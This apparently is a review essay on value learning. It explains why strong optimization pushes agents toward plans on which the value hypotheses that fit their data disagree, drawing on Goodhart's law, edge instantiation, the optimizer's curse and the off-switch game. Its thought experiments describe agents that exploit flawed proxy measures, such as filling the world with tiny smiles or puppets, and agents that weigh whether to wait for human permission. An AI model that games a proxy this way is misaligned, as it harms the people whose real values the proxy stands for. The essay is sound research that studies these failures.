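# Why strong optimization leads agents to cases where value hypotheses disagree

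## Learning values from examples, and asking when the examples do not settle the matter

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system work out what people want from evidence, such as rated outcomes or people's choices, instead of from a rule its designers wrote by hand. The basic difficulty is that a finite set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule, and rules that agree in everyday cases can disagree sharply in strange ones. A system that only sorts everyday cases may never encounter a case where the rules disagree, but an agent that searches hard for the best plan might encounter them constantly, because the plan that scores best may well be a strange one. A natural remedy is for the agent to ask people whenever the examples leave the answer open, but how well that works depends on how often a planning agent has to ask.

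### Several rules can fit the same examples

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared value learning to teaching a computer to recognize cats. Writing a formal test for "cat" by hand is nearly hopeless, but a programmer can train a recognizer on labelled pictures. A value learner would similarly train on labelled outcomes. In Soares's sketch, the system uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each available action, rates those outcomes, and takes the action with the best-rated one. New labelled examples adjust the ratings.

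A *value hypothesis* is a candidate rule that assigns a value to every outcome or plan. It is a *reward hypothesis* when the value is a reward signal of the kind that trains an agent by trial and error. The *data-consistent hypotheses* are those that fit everything people have so far told or shown the agent. *Disagreement* on a plan is the highest value these hypotheses give it minus the lowest. A plan is *ambiguous* when its disagreement exceeds a threshold that the designers choose. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk for a general audience, gives the simple example of a classifier that trains on photographs of house cats and dogs and then receives a photograph of a wild cat. "House cats" and "cats of every sort" both fit the training photographs perfectly, but they give different answers for the new one.

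The standard illustration is a story Soares tells about a classifier trained to separate pictures of woods with a hidden tank from pictures of empty woods. It did very well, even on pictures held back from training, but did badly on new ones. In the original set, all the pictures of one kind came from a sunny day and all the others from a cloudy day, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness.

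This is a parable, and the events probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from several decades. They contradict each other on the army, the decade, the number of photographs and the kind of tank, and none can be traced to an original report. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus already called the story a "legend" when they printed it in 1992. It most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in the early 1960s that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, repeats the parable but adds a case with a named witness, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. He told them about a classifier in his laboratory that sorted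 microscope slides of bugs very accurately. The laboratory had prepared different bugs on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the bubbles in the slides to tell them apart.

Soares worried that the same mistake in value learning would be more dangerous and harder to spot. Suppose the training set contains real happy people, rated high, and real people in pointless suffering, rated low. Both "happy people are good" and "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are good" fit this set, but a system that acted on the second might fill the world with cheerful animatronic puppets. One example of such a puppet, labelled worthless, would rule out the second hypothesis, but the person assembling the data could easily fail to think of it.

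### Asking instead of guessing

Soares concluded that a safe value learner must be able to notice plausibly important dimensions that its training data do not cover, and then query its operators about them. A *query* is a question to a person about the value of a plan or the right action. Soares listed how to find those dimensions as an open problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's page on *inductive ambiguity* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, describes how an agent could ask plenty of questions and still not learn what the user means. In the version of the parable where the tanks stand in the sun, the agent first learns to go by brightness, because that is the simplest rule that fits the examples. Like many query-learning methods, it then asks about cases near the rule's boundary, which here are fields of random pixels at middling brightness. The baffled user correctly answers "not a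 tank" every time, and the agent concludes that tanks need quite a lot of sun, which is a more precise version of the wrong rule. Yudkowsky wanted an agent that notices when two quite different ideas both explain the examples and checks which one the user had in mind.

Taylor and colleagues put this problem first among their eight research topics. They asked for robust methods of identifying such ambiguities automatically and "querying the user only when necessary". Limiting the queries matters because an agent that asks about everything saves nobody any work. Raising the threshold reduces the number of questions but lets larger errors go unflagged. If the correct value hypothesis is among those consistent with the data, each of those hypotheses is off by at most the threshold on any plan the agent does not flag. Taylor and colleagues had strict guarantees in mind, such as the system making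 no significant mistakes after some initial period, and those leave little room for a high threshold.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the Arbital page that the hard part is motivating the system to respect people's preferences about when it should ask. He thought a moderately sophisticated reasoner could already predict what a person would say about two competing ways to classify an odd picture. Soares had made the related point that a system with a good enough model of people might already have the information it needs, and the difficulty would be getting it to use that information in the right way. This seems a fair criticism of the parable, where any adult could guess what the army wanted. It is weaker for plans that no person has ever considered, because people may have no settled reaction to predict.

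### Which disagreements bear on a choice

An agent that asks about every gap in its data will ask many irrelevant questions. Soares imagined a system that spends its first week asking its programmers about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. People obviously care more about whether the human-shaped things have brains than about whether they live on mountains, but the training data need not make this obvious to the system. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a household robot asks about the colour of the walls when it is supposed to be baking a cake.

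An agent can use decision theory to discard some of these questions. *Value of Information* (2026), a framework for deciding when an AI agent should question its user, defines a question's value as the expected value of the agent's best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of its best choice now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it. If no question's value exceeds that burden, the agent acts without asking.

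The value of asking a question depends on whether the answer could change the agent's choice, not on how much the hypotheses disagree. Suppose an agent can either treat sick people or build happy-looking puppets. Treating people is worth 10 under every hypothesis. Building puppets is worth 30 if brains do not matter and −30 if they do, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. If it acts now, it treats people and gets 10, because building puppets has an expected value of zero. If it first asks whether brains matter, it will get 30 half the time and 10 the other half, or 20 on average, so asking is worth 10. Now add two hypotheses that differ by 100 over whether a west wind is good, where neither plan affects the wind. They disagree more about the value of each plan than the hypotheses about brains did. But asking about the wind is worth nothing, because the answer would raise or lower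 the value of both plans equally and the agent would make the same choice either way.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to agents that learn a reward from expensive human answers. A method that tries to reduce uncertainty about the reward everywhere may waste queries that do not help it find the best policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). The paper's method keeps a set of policies that could plausibly be best and asks questions whose answers would separate their expected returns, because if the candidates would do about equally well, it does not much matter which is best.

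This solves only part of Soares's problem. A real building project can put people on a mountain or in a valley, so an agent with no idea whether people care more about altitude or about brains could rate the two questions as equally important. To rank them, it needs some prior knowledge of people, and Soares suggested looking at how humans learn concepts from a handful of examples. The agent's power also matters. Disagreement about the wind is relevant only if the agent can change the weather, so the more an agent can change, the fewer disagreements it can safely ignore.

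### Inputs from a fixed source and inputs that the agent chooses

Machine learning has a large literature on active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples people label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a toy example with 400 points of two kinds. A classifier trained with 30 labels on randomly drawn points reached an accuracy of 0.7. With 30 labels on the points it was least sure of, it reached 0.9. Results like this are the main reason to hope that a value learner could learn from few queries.

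In the usual setting, though, the learner chooses only which inputs to ask about. The inputs come from a fixed source, either a pool of collected examples or a stream that arrives one at a time, and the learner later works on more inputs from the same source. Settles notes that this keeps the questions sensible, since every query is a real example. In 1992, Baum and Lang let a learner compose its own queries about handwritten characters, and many of the images it produced were hybrids that the human labellers could not recognize as any symbol.

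An agent that makes plans is more like the composing learner. It invents candidate plans, compares them, and carries out the one it rates highest, so it selects the cases to which it applies its values. Taylor and colleagues thought it far too strong for this purpose to make the standard assumption that future inputs resemble a source the learner could sample during training. They pointed out that the statistical guarantees no longer hold once the system's behaviour affects the inputs it receives, as when an enemy learns of the tank detector and starts to disguise his tanks.

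*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how mistakes can compound when a learner merely imitates an expert. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in situations that the expert gets into. A single mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where its training is no guide and another mistake is more likely. The expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can therefore be as high as *T*²ε, compared with about *T*ε if mistakes did not compound. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is ten mistakes instead of a tenth of one. Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner act, having the expert label the situations it reaches, and retraining it on everything collected so far. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to *T*, provided the expert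 could recover quickly from a mistake. This method requires the expert to answer questions about whatever situations the learner reaches.

The *T*² result does not cover a planner that deliberately leaves familiar ground whenever it finds a higher score elsewhere, because their learner strays only by accident. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) comes closer to this case. It derives a limit on how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one, based on how uncertain the reward is in the states that the best policy would visit. Uncertainty about states that are common in the training data but off that policy's path does not affect the limit in the same way. The paper's method has to approximate which states the best policy would visit, because that policy depends on the reward the agent is still learning.

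Strong optimization can greatly raise the *query rate*, the share of decisions on which the agent asks. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans people ordinarily come up with is ambiguous. An agent that only judged plans proposed by people would ask on about one decision in 10,000. Now suppose the agent searches through a million such plans, about 100 of them ambiguous, and carries out the one that scores highest. If a plan's score is unrelated to whether it is ambiguous, the winner will still be ambiguous one time in 10,000. If ambiguous plans tend to score highest, the winner may be ambiguous every time, and the agent would then ask at every decision. The rate of ambiguity among ordinary plans is the same in both cases, so measuring it cannot show which case applies. Ordinary testing has the same weakness because, as Soares warned, designers will probably leave out of the tests any dimension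 of value they left out of the training set.

Frequent queries would be a serious defect. A commenter on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article about AI systems that carry out limited orders from people, objected that needing a human for every medium- or long-term decision "will rapidly become impractical". The page *user querying* raises the possibility that an agent flags so many plans as suspicious that the truly bad ones are often not among the thousand a user has time to check.

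Does optimization lead an agent towards the plans its data-consistent hypotheses disagree about? If so, must the agent ask all the time?

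## The case that strong optimization leads to disagreement

An agent that searches hard often settles on an extreme plan, and value hypotheses that agree about ordinary plans may assign very different values to extreme ones. Together, these claims would explain why a planning agent might keep finding ambiguous plans. Good arguments support both claims, but each fails in some ordinary circumstances.

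### Why the best-scoring plan is often extreme

Soares compared the problem to linear programming, which maximizes a linear objective within linear limits. The limits form a region with flat sides and corners, and the maximum occurs at a corner, and sometimes along a whole edge. Suppose a workshop has 100 hours, and each chair or table takes one hour to make. If chairs earn slightly more than tables, the workshop earns most by making 100 chairs and no tables. Soares thought that for roughly the same reason, the best solution to a goal tends to lie on a corner or edge of the space of possibilities. This is only an analogy, because the theorem requires everything to be linear and most real goals are not.

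The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a related point in 2014 that does not rely on corners. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens because the variables usually compete for the same resources. For example, an agent that scores a taxi ride only by its speed would give up any amount of comfort to arrive a second sooner.

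Soares applied this to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who suggested training a system to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then having a more intelligent system bring about as much of it as possible. Soares described possible outcomes by three quantities: how many human-shaped things look happy, how big they are on average, and how much they matter morally. Historically, nearly everything that looked happy was a person, roughly two metres tall, who mattered a great deal. But making the things very small allows the highest count, and the smallest things that can imitate happiness matter very little. Hibbard's goal covers only the count, so an agent pursuing it has no reason to stay near outcomes like those of the past. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

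In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky gave this tendency its name. It occurs when the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme that people find unnatural. Yudkowsky distinguished it from plain ambiguity. Many objects count as smiling faces, and one picked at random might not be what the programmers had in mind. But an agent that maximizes the number of smiles makes them as tiny as it can, so that it can make more. Yudkowsky thought ambiguity would be a severe problem for any powerful agent, and that a drive towards extremes makes it worse because the agent will systematically "exploit" the ambiguity.

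Modest goals do not obviously help. Yudkowsky imagined an agent that scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets might succeed with probability 99.9%. If building a crowd of helpers to keep refilling the cauldron raises that to 99.99%, an agent that maximizes its expected score will build them. If one extreme plan is banned, the agent often switches to another. For example, an agent forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms might build small machines that build bigger ones to do the carrying.

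These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky presented edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced agents. Soares did have one real case, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm in 2002 to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the circuit board's printed tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. It would have produced an ordinary oscillator if it had run on an abstract model of the board with every feature that people thought relevant.

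### Why value hypotheses come apart at the extremes

Hypotheses that fit the data often disagree about extreme plans, though they might all agree about a particular one. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) explains why. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms seldom has the strongest grip. Happiness research has the same pattern. Scandinavian countries come first if researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries if they ask about positive emotions, and African countries if they ask how meaningful life is. Nobody has to choose between these measures to see that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander thought people learn the word "happiness" from easy cases like that one and form slightly different ideas of it. They might then agree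 on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice the difference.

Alexander compared moral systems to grip strength and arm strength, which usually go together but diverge at the extremes. Utilitarians (who want to maximize total well-being), religious believers and people who follow fixed moral rules all favour charity and condemn stealing from the poor. A system that got such cases wrong would never have seemed plausible. But given unlimited power, the utilitarian in his essay fills the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer has everyone singing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander came to doubt the comparison with strength, because someone with a very strong grip still has fairly strong arms, whereas the believer considers the utilitarian's best universe an abomination. He preferred to compare moral systems to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area,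 which share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map.

The risk to an agent depends on which comparison is right. If its hypotheses diverge the way grip and arm strength do, the best plan under one of them will still be good under the others, and a wrong guess will do little harm. If they diverge the way the train lines do, a wrong guess could be disastrous. Alexander's moral examples are caricatures, and many utilitarians would reject the rats. The examples make it plausible that some sensible-looking hypotheses diverge as the train lines do, but they don't show how many do.

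### A worked example with two features

Suppose every plan has two features, *x* and *y*, such as how happy people are and how happy they look, and the two were equal in all past data. Then every rule that gives a plan the value *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*, with *w* from 0 to 1, fits the data perfectly, because it gives the value *x* whenever *x* = *y*. On a new plan, the rules give values ranging from the smaller of *x* and *y* to the larger, so their disagreement is |*x* − *y*|. Let *r* stand for the agent's power, and assume that neither feature can be negative.

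If the agent can reach any plan with *x*² + *y*² ≤ *r*², the available plans form a quarter of a disc. An agent that simply trusts the hypothesis *w* = 0.9 will pick the plan (0.99*r*, 0.11*r*), where disagreement is 0.88*r*. That plan is worth 0.91*r* under *w* = 0.9 but only 0.20*r* under *w* = 0.1. The balanced plan, with 0.71*r* of each feature, is worth 0.71*r* under every hypothesis, but the agent gives it up for a fairly small gain under the hypothesis it trusts. Disagreement grows in proportion to the agent's power, so it will exceed any fixed threshold if the agent is strong enough.

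An agent can also make a *mean-value choice*, which means picking the plan with the highest average value across its hypotheses, weighted by their probability. If every *w* is equally likely, the average value of a plan is (*x* + *y*)/2. The best plan on the quarter disc then has *x* = *y*, and the hypotheses agree on its value however powerful the agent is.

The outcome is different if the limit is √*x* + √*y* ≤ √*r*. The agent can then have *r* of one feature and none of the other, or only *r*/4 of each. The mean value is *r*/2 at either corner but *r*/4 at the balanced plan. An agent that maximizes mean value therefore chooses a corner, where the plan is worth *r* under one hypothesis and nothing under the other, and disagreement is as large as it can be.

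| Plans within reach | Agent that trusts *w* = 0.9 | Mean-value choice with every *w* equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² + *y*² ≤ *r*² | (0.99*r*, 0.11*r*), disagreement 0.88*r* | (0.71*r*, 0.71*r*), no disagreement |
| *x* + *y* ≤ *r* | (*r*, 0), disagreement *r* | a tie between all plans with *x* + *y* = *r* |
| √*x* + √*y* ≤ √*r* | (*r*, 0), disagreement *r* | (*r*, 0) or (0, *r*), disagreement *r* |

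The middle row is the linear case that Soares used for his analogy. If the agent thinks *x* is even slightly more likely to matter than *y*, the tie breaks and the agent goes all the way to (*r*, 0).

The essay *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that can stand on a left square or a right square. It thinks there is a 50.1% chance that people want it on the left and a 49.9% chance that they want it on the right, and it cannot find out more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever, since moving back and forth would only waste time. According to the essay, even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have accepted this policy in advance, before knowing which side would come out slightly more likely.

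The robot's choice also depends on what other options it has. The left square is worth 1 per turn if people want left and 0 if they want right. If another square is worth 0.7 and 0.5, its average is higher, about 0.6 against 0.5, so the robot goes there and disagreement falls from 1 to 0.2 per turn. If the other square is instead worth 1.5 and −0.1, its average is 0.7, so the robot still picks it, but disagreement rises to 1.6. Diminishing returns tend to reduce disagreement. If each further turn on a square is worth a little less, the robot keeps returning to both squares. The essay suggests that people fear extreme outcomes partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns. Nobody would accept a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun as a fair trade. In the two-feature example, if value grew with the logarithm of each feature, an agent maximizing mean value would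 pick the balanced plan even under the third limit, because a plan with none of one feature would be infinitely bad under almost every hypothesis.

Whether optimization leads to disagreement depends on the trade-offs open to the agent and on how it combines its hypotheses. An agent that commits to one hypothesis will usually reach an outcome that the others rate poorly. An agent that averages its hypotheses will do so mainly where specializing scores higher on average than compromising. Each is often the better option in practice, since fixed costs favor doing a lot of one thing and diminishing returns favor mixtures.

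### How search makes rare plans common

An agent may also choose from a long list of candidate plans. The *base distribution* describes which plans an ordinary process, such as a person planning, would produce and how often. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a search favours high-scoring plans over typical plans from the base distribution. A simple way to vary this pressure is to draw *N* plans from the base distribution, keep the highest-scoring one, and change *N*.

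Suppose again that one plan in 10,000 is ambiguous, and that every ambiguous plan outranks every other plan. The best of *N* plans is then ambiguous whenever the draw contains an ambiguous plan. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9999^*N*, which is about 1% for the best of 100, 63% for the best of 10,000, and 99.995% for the best of 100,000. If rank and ambiguity are unrelated, the probability stays at one in 10,000 however many plans are drawn, so the argument needs a reason to expect ambiguous plans to rank high.

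One such reason is the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be one whose value was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. This gap grows with the number of options, to about 2.5 for 100 and 4.4 for 100,000.

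An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value is especially likely to pick one whose estimate is noisy. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a page on what happens when an agent optimizes an imperfect stand-in for human values, gives an example with ten actions. Five are truly worth 10, and their estimates have errors of about 2. The other five are truly worth −20, with errors of about 100. The agent will pick one of the bad actions about nine times in ten. If its estimates are noisiest where its hypotheses about value disagree most, it will tend to pick plans that those hypotheses disagree about.

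But this applies only to an agent that takes its estimates at face value. Smith and Winkler recommended correcting each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and correcting noisy estimates the most. An agent that did this properly might avoid ambiguous plans. Suppose the true values of all plans vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. For plans the agent measures with a standard error of 0.5, the corrected estimates have a standard deviation of 0.89. For plans it measures with a standard error of 2, the standard deviation is only 0.45, because the agent gives such poor measurements little weight. Almost all the plans at the top of a long list will then be ones the agent understands well.

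The agent loses this protection if strange plans vary more in value than ordinary ones. A plan to redesign an economy, for example, might turn out far better or far worse than a plan to repaint a fence. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is strange, the true values of strange plans have a standard deviation of 5, and the agent measures them with an error of 2. Its corrected estimates for strange plans then have a standard deviation of 4.6. The value of each remains uncertain by about 1.9, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary plan measured with an error of 0.5. The plan with the highest corrected estimate will be strange about 0.3% of the time if the agent searches 100 plans, and more than 80% of the time if it searches 100,000. The agent is reasoning correctly when it picks a strange plan, because some of them do look excellent on the evidence, but these are also the plans it knows least about.

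### An agent's error and its disagreement

Economists have a related principle, *Goodhart's law*, named after Charles Goodhart. A common version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For instance, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which encourages long programs more than useful ones. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimizing a measure weakens its link to what it stands for.

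Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. If an agent optimizes a measure *U* that stands in for people's true values *V*, it will tend to find the places where *U* is higher than *V*. This requires no ill will, because the agent looks for high values of *U*, and those are unusually likely to be overestimates. A more powerful agent searches more possibilities, so it can find smaller flaws in *U*.

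This is an argument that optimization finds errors, which are not the same as disagreement. The error is the gap between *U* and *V*. The agent cannot calculate it without access to *V*, but it can calculate disagreement from its own hypotheses. Suppose every hypothesis the agent considers assigns high value to smiling faces regardless of size. Then the hypotheses all rate tiny artificial smiles highly, so they don't disagree, but the error is enormous. Disagreement can also occur without error, when the agent's best guess is exactly right but some unlikely hypothesis makes the plan look ambiguous.

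If the agent's hypotheses include the correct one, an assumption known as *realizability*, the error can never be larger than the disagreement among the hypotheses. Any large error that optimization finds will therefore come with a large disagreement that the agent can detect. Without realizability there is no such limit, and Yudkowsky expected a strong search to find the plans where the agent is confident and wrong.

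*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that people often lump together. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The paper also describes cases where an intervention breaks the causal link between the two or another agent exploits the measure.

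Of the variants of Goodhart's law, extremal Goodhart is the most closely related to disagreement between value hypotheses. Manheim and Garrabrant gave the example of a curve fitted to data from a narrow range. Terms that are too small to notice in that range can become important outside it. Suppose one hypothesis gives a plan the value *x* and another gives it *x* − 0.001*x*³. At *x* = 2 they differ by 0.008, too little for slightly noisy ratings to reveal. At *x* = 30 the first gives 30 and the second gives 3. An agent that considers both hypotheses will notice this disagreement, but one that keeps only the simpler hypothesis will not.

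They also described measures that fail beyond a certain point, such as a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. No amount of data from calm days would reveal this. The agent would have to think of the possibility on its own, much as someone training Soares's value learner would have to think of animatronic puppets.

### When optimizing an imperfect measure works well

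Arbital's page credits Garrabrant with a counterexample to any claim that optimizing an imperfect measure always ends badly. Suppose *X* is what people want, *Y* is what the agent can measure, and the two follow correlated normal distributions (bell curves). Then picking the plan with the highest *Y* is the best way to get a high *X*. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the best of a million plans will have a *Y* of about 4.9 and, on average, an *X* of about 2.4, which is higher than the *X* of 99% of plans in the base distribution.

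The same plan might still be ambiguous. If the agent's data do not show whether people care about *X* or *Y*, the two hypotheses' scores will differ by about 2.4 on the winning plan, but by only 0.8 on a typical one. Optimization has tripled the disagreement even though the plan is excellent under both hypotheses. An agent that asked about every ambiguous plan would ask about this one, but the answer would probably not make it regret its choice.

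The good outcome depends on there being no limit to how far plans can go. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier essay by Garrabrant, restricts the same correlated plans to the inside of a large circle. Searching through more plans improves both quantities at first, but with enough searching the agent gets close to the point on the circle where the measured quantity is highest and the other quantity is zero. The shape of the boundary, rather than the correlation, then determines what the agent finds. The same thing happens in the two-feature example when an agent on the quarter disc trusts *w* = 1.

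Even with no boundary, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied an agent that scores each plan by its true value plus an independent error and accepts only plans that score above some bar. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, then as the bar rises, the average true value of accepted plans approaches that of plans picked at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, that average instead grows without limit.

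*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay by Kwa and Thomas, explains the intuition. In a normal distribution, each further step from the mean is much rarer than the one before. Fewer than 1% of the values above four standard deviations are also above five. A very high sum of true value and error is therefore most likely to come from both being fairly high. With heavy tails, one enormous term is likelier than two large ones. If errors have the heavier tail, the enormous term will nearly always be the error.

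The same reasoning applies to disagreement. Suppose a hypothesis scores each plan by adding two unrelated parts, one shared by all the hypotheses and one specific to it. If the specific part has the heavier tail, the hypothesis's top-scoring plans will get nearly all their value from that part, and the other hypotheses will give those plans ordinary scores. If both parts are normally distributed, its top-scoring plans will also do well on the shared part. Ordinary cases contain little information about tails, so it is hard to tell from them which situation applies.

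Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested (neural networks that score an AI system's outputs after training on human judgments) looked light-tailed. But they warned that this is reassuring only if the error is independent of true value, which is probably false in practice. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives an example in which true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Plans with a value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. If the error affected every plan equally, selecting harder would find better and better plans. Removing the error from the best plans makes the agent's choices worse, because strong selection then finds plans whose true value is at most about 1, since mediocre plans with large lucky errors are far more common than superb plans.

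Another commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", since ending up no better off than without optimization only returns people to where they started. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a standard term in machine learning, and that a model with independent errors can never do worse than the starting point. Actual harm occurs only if the things that raise the score also damage something else.

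### When a goal leaves something out

Competition for resources can cause that kind of damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and a robot whose goal mentions only some of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, but increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal, so it would not have finished optimizing.

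Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system's goal counts only revenue and engagement, and none of the four amounts can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1.

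This model has one fixed goal and no competing hypotheses, but we can easily add some. Suppose all four attributes were equal in the past data. Then "the sum of all four" and "twice the sum of revenue and engagement" fit the data equally well. At the state the system reaches, they give 14.1 and 28.3, so the harm shows up as disagreement between the hypotheses. An agent that thought the two equally likely and made a mean-value choice would pick about 6.7 each of revenue and engagement and 2.2 each of diversity and well-being. The total would be 17.9, much closer to the best possible, but the hypotheses would still disagree by 8.9. Averaging removed all the disagreement on the quarter disc only because the two features there were treated alike, whereas here both hypotheses value revenue and engagement and only one values diversity and well-being.

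Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the damage can become arbitrarily large. The first is, roughly, that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or bad. The second is that some attribute the goal leaves out can fall low enough. If both hold, optimizing any incomplete goal will eventually push people's well-being below any given level.

Another comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that the paper's model assumes raising one attribute always uses up budget, whereas in the real world people often find changes that improve several things at once. This is a fair objection for weak optimization, which can leave many such changes undiscovered. A strong optimizer would find them early and then have only trade-offs left.

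Sven Neth argued in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak to prove that harm will happen, because harm also requires that some attribute the goal leaves out can fall very low. In Neth's example, two features *x* and *y* can take any values from zero upwards with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and people care about their sum. Optimizing *x* alone leads to about (4.25, 0), which is worse than starting at (3, 3) but slightly better than starting at (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and optimizing an incomplete goal can do harm even if such a limit exists.

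Neth proposed replacing it with a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some feature the goal omits is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Optimizing the incomplete goal must then eventually make things worse than they are now. This condition seems to better fit the cases people worry about, such as a world with no freedom, and it does not require well-being to be measurable on a numerical scale. The result still concerns only the long run. The first steps might help, and Neth's theorem cannot be used to predict when they would stop helping.

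Neth's example also shows that harm and disagreement are different. Under the hypotheses from the two-feature example, the plan (4.25, 0) has a disagreement of 4.25 whether the world started at (2, 2) or (3, 3), but people gain in one case and lose in the other. Disagreement indicates how much is at stake if the agent has the wrong hypothesis, but the agent cannot conclude from disagreement alone that a plan is bad.

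*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contains the most sweeping recent result. It compares an agent that acts at random with a highly capable agent that optimizes an arbitrary goal. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its goal contains a minimum amount of information about what people want. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer among those that an arbitrary goal would produce. The second is one divided by the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome.

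The information this requires depends heavily on the values assumed. Suppose even the easiest outcome is attainable with a probability of only one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, and the figure that represents optimizing an arbitrary goal is 0.01. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with modern training data. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggested that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of such outcomes to fall back on.

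Their theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They extended it to outcomes that come in groups of equal value, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the rest. Both versions rule out the generalization that a value learner depends on. Without it, an agent's hypotheses would disagree about nearly every plan that people had not already rated, and a strong search would almost always choose one of those plans. Generalization could make the disagreement much smaller, but the theorem does not determine by how much. The theorem also covers only agents with a fixed goal, so it does not apply to an agent that keeps several hypotheses, notices that they disagree about its favourite plan, and asks a person before acting.

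## The reply that an agent uncertain about values will ask or hold back

An agent that keeps several value hypotheses doesn't have to act on the one it finds most likely. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley argued that such an agent has reasons of its own to ask people, or to leave a doubtful plan alone, because it aims to give people what they want and knows it may be mistaken about what that is. They study this with *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine share one reward but only the person knows what it is, so the machine must infer it from the person's actions. If they are right, a strong search may still find plans on which the hypotheses disagree, but the agent will check before carrying them out.

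### Why an uncertain agent would wait for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single decision. A robot has a plan but does not know its value to a person. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or press its off switch.

Suppose the person is rational and allows the plan exactly when its value is positive. Then the robot loses nothing by waiting, because the person will stop only harmful plans. The paper proves that waiting is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

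Suppose the plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 9 on average, because the person blocks the plan when it is bad. The difference of 5 is the *value of information* that the robot gets by asking.

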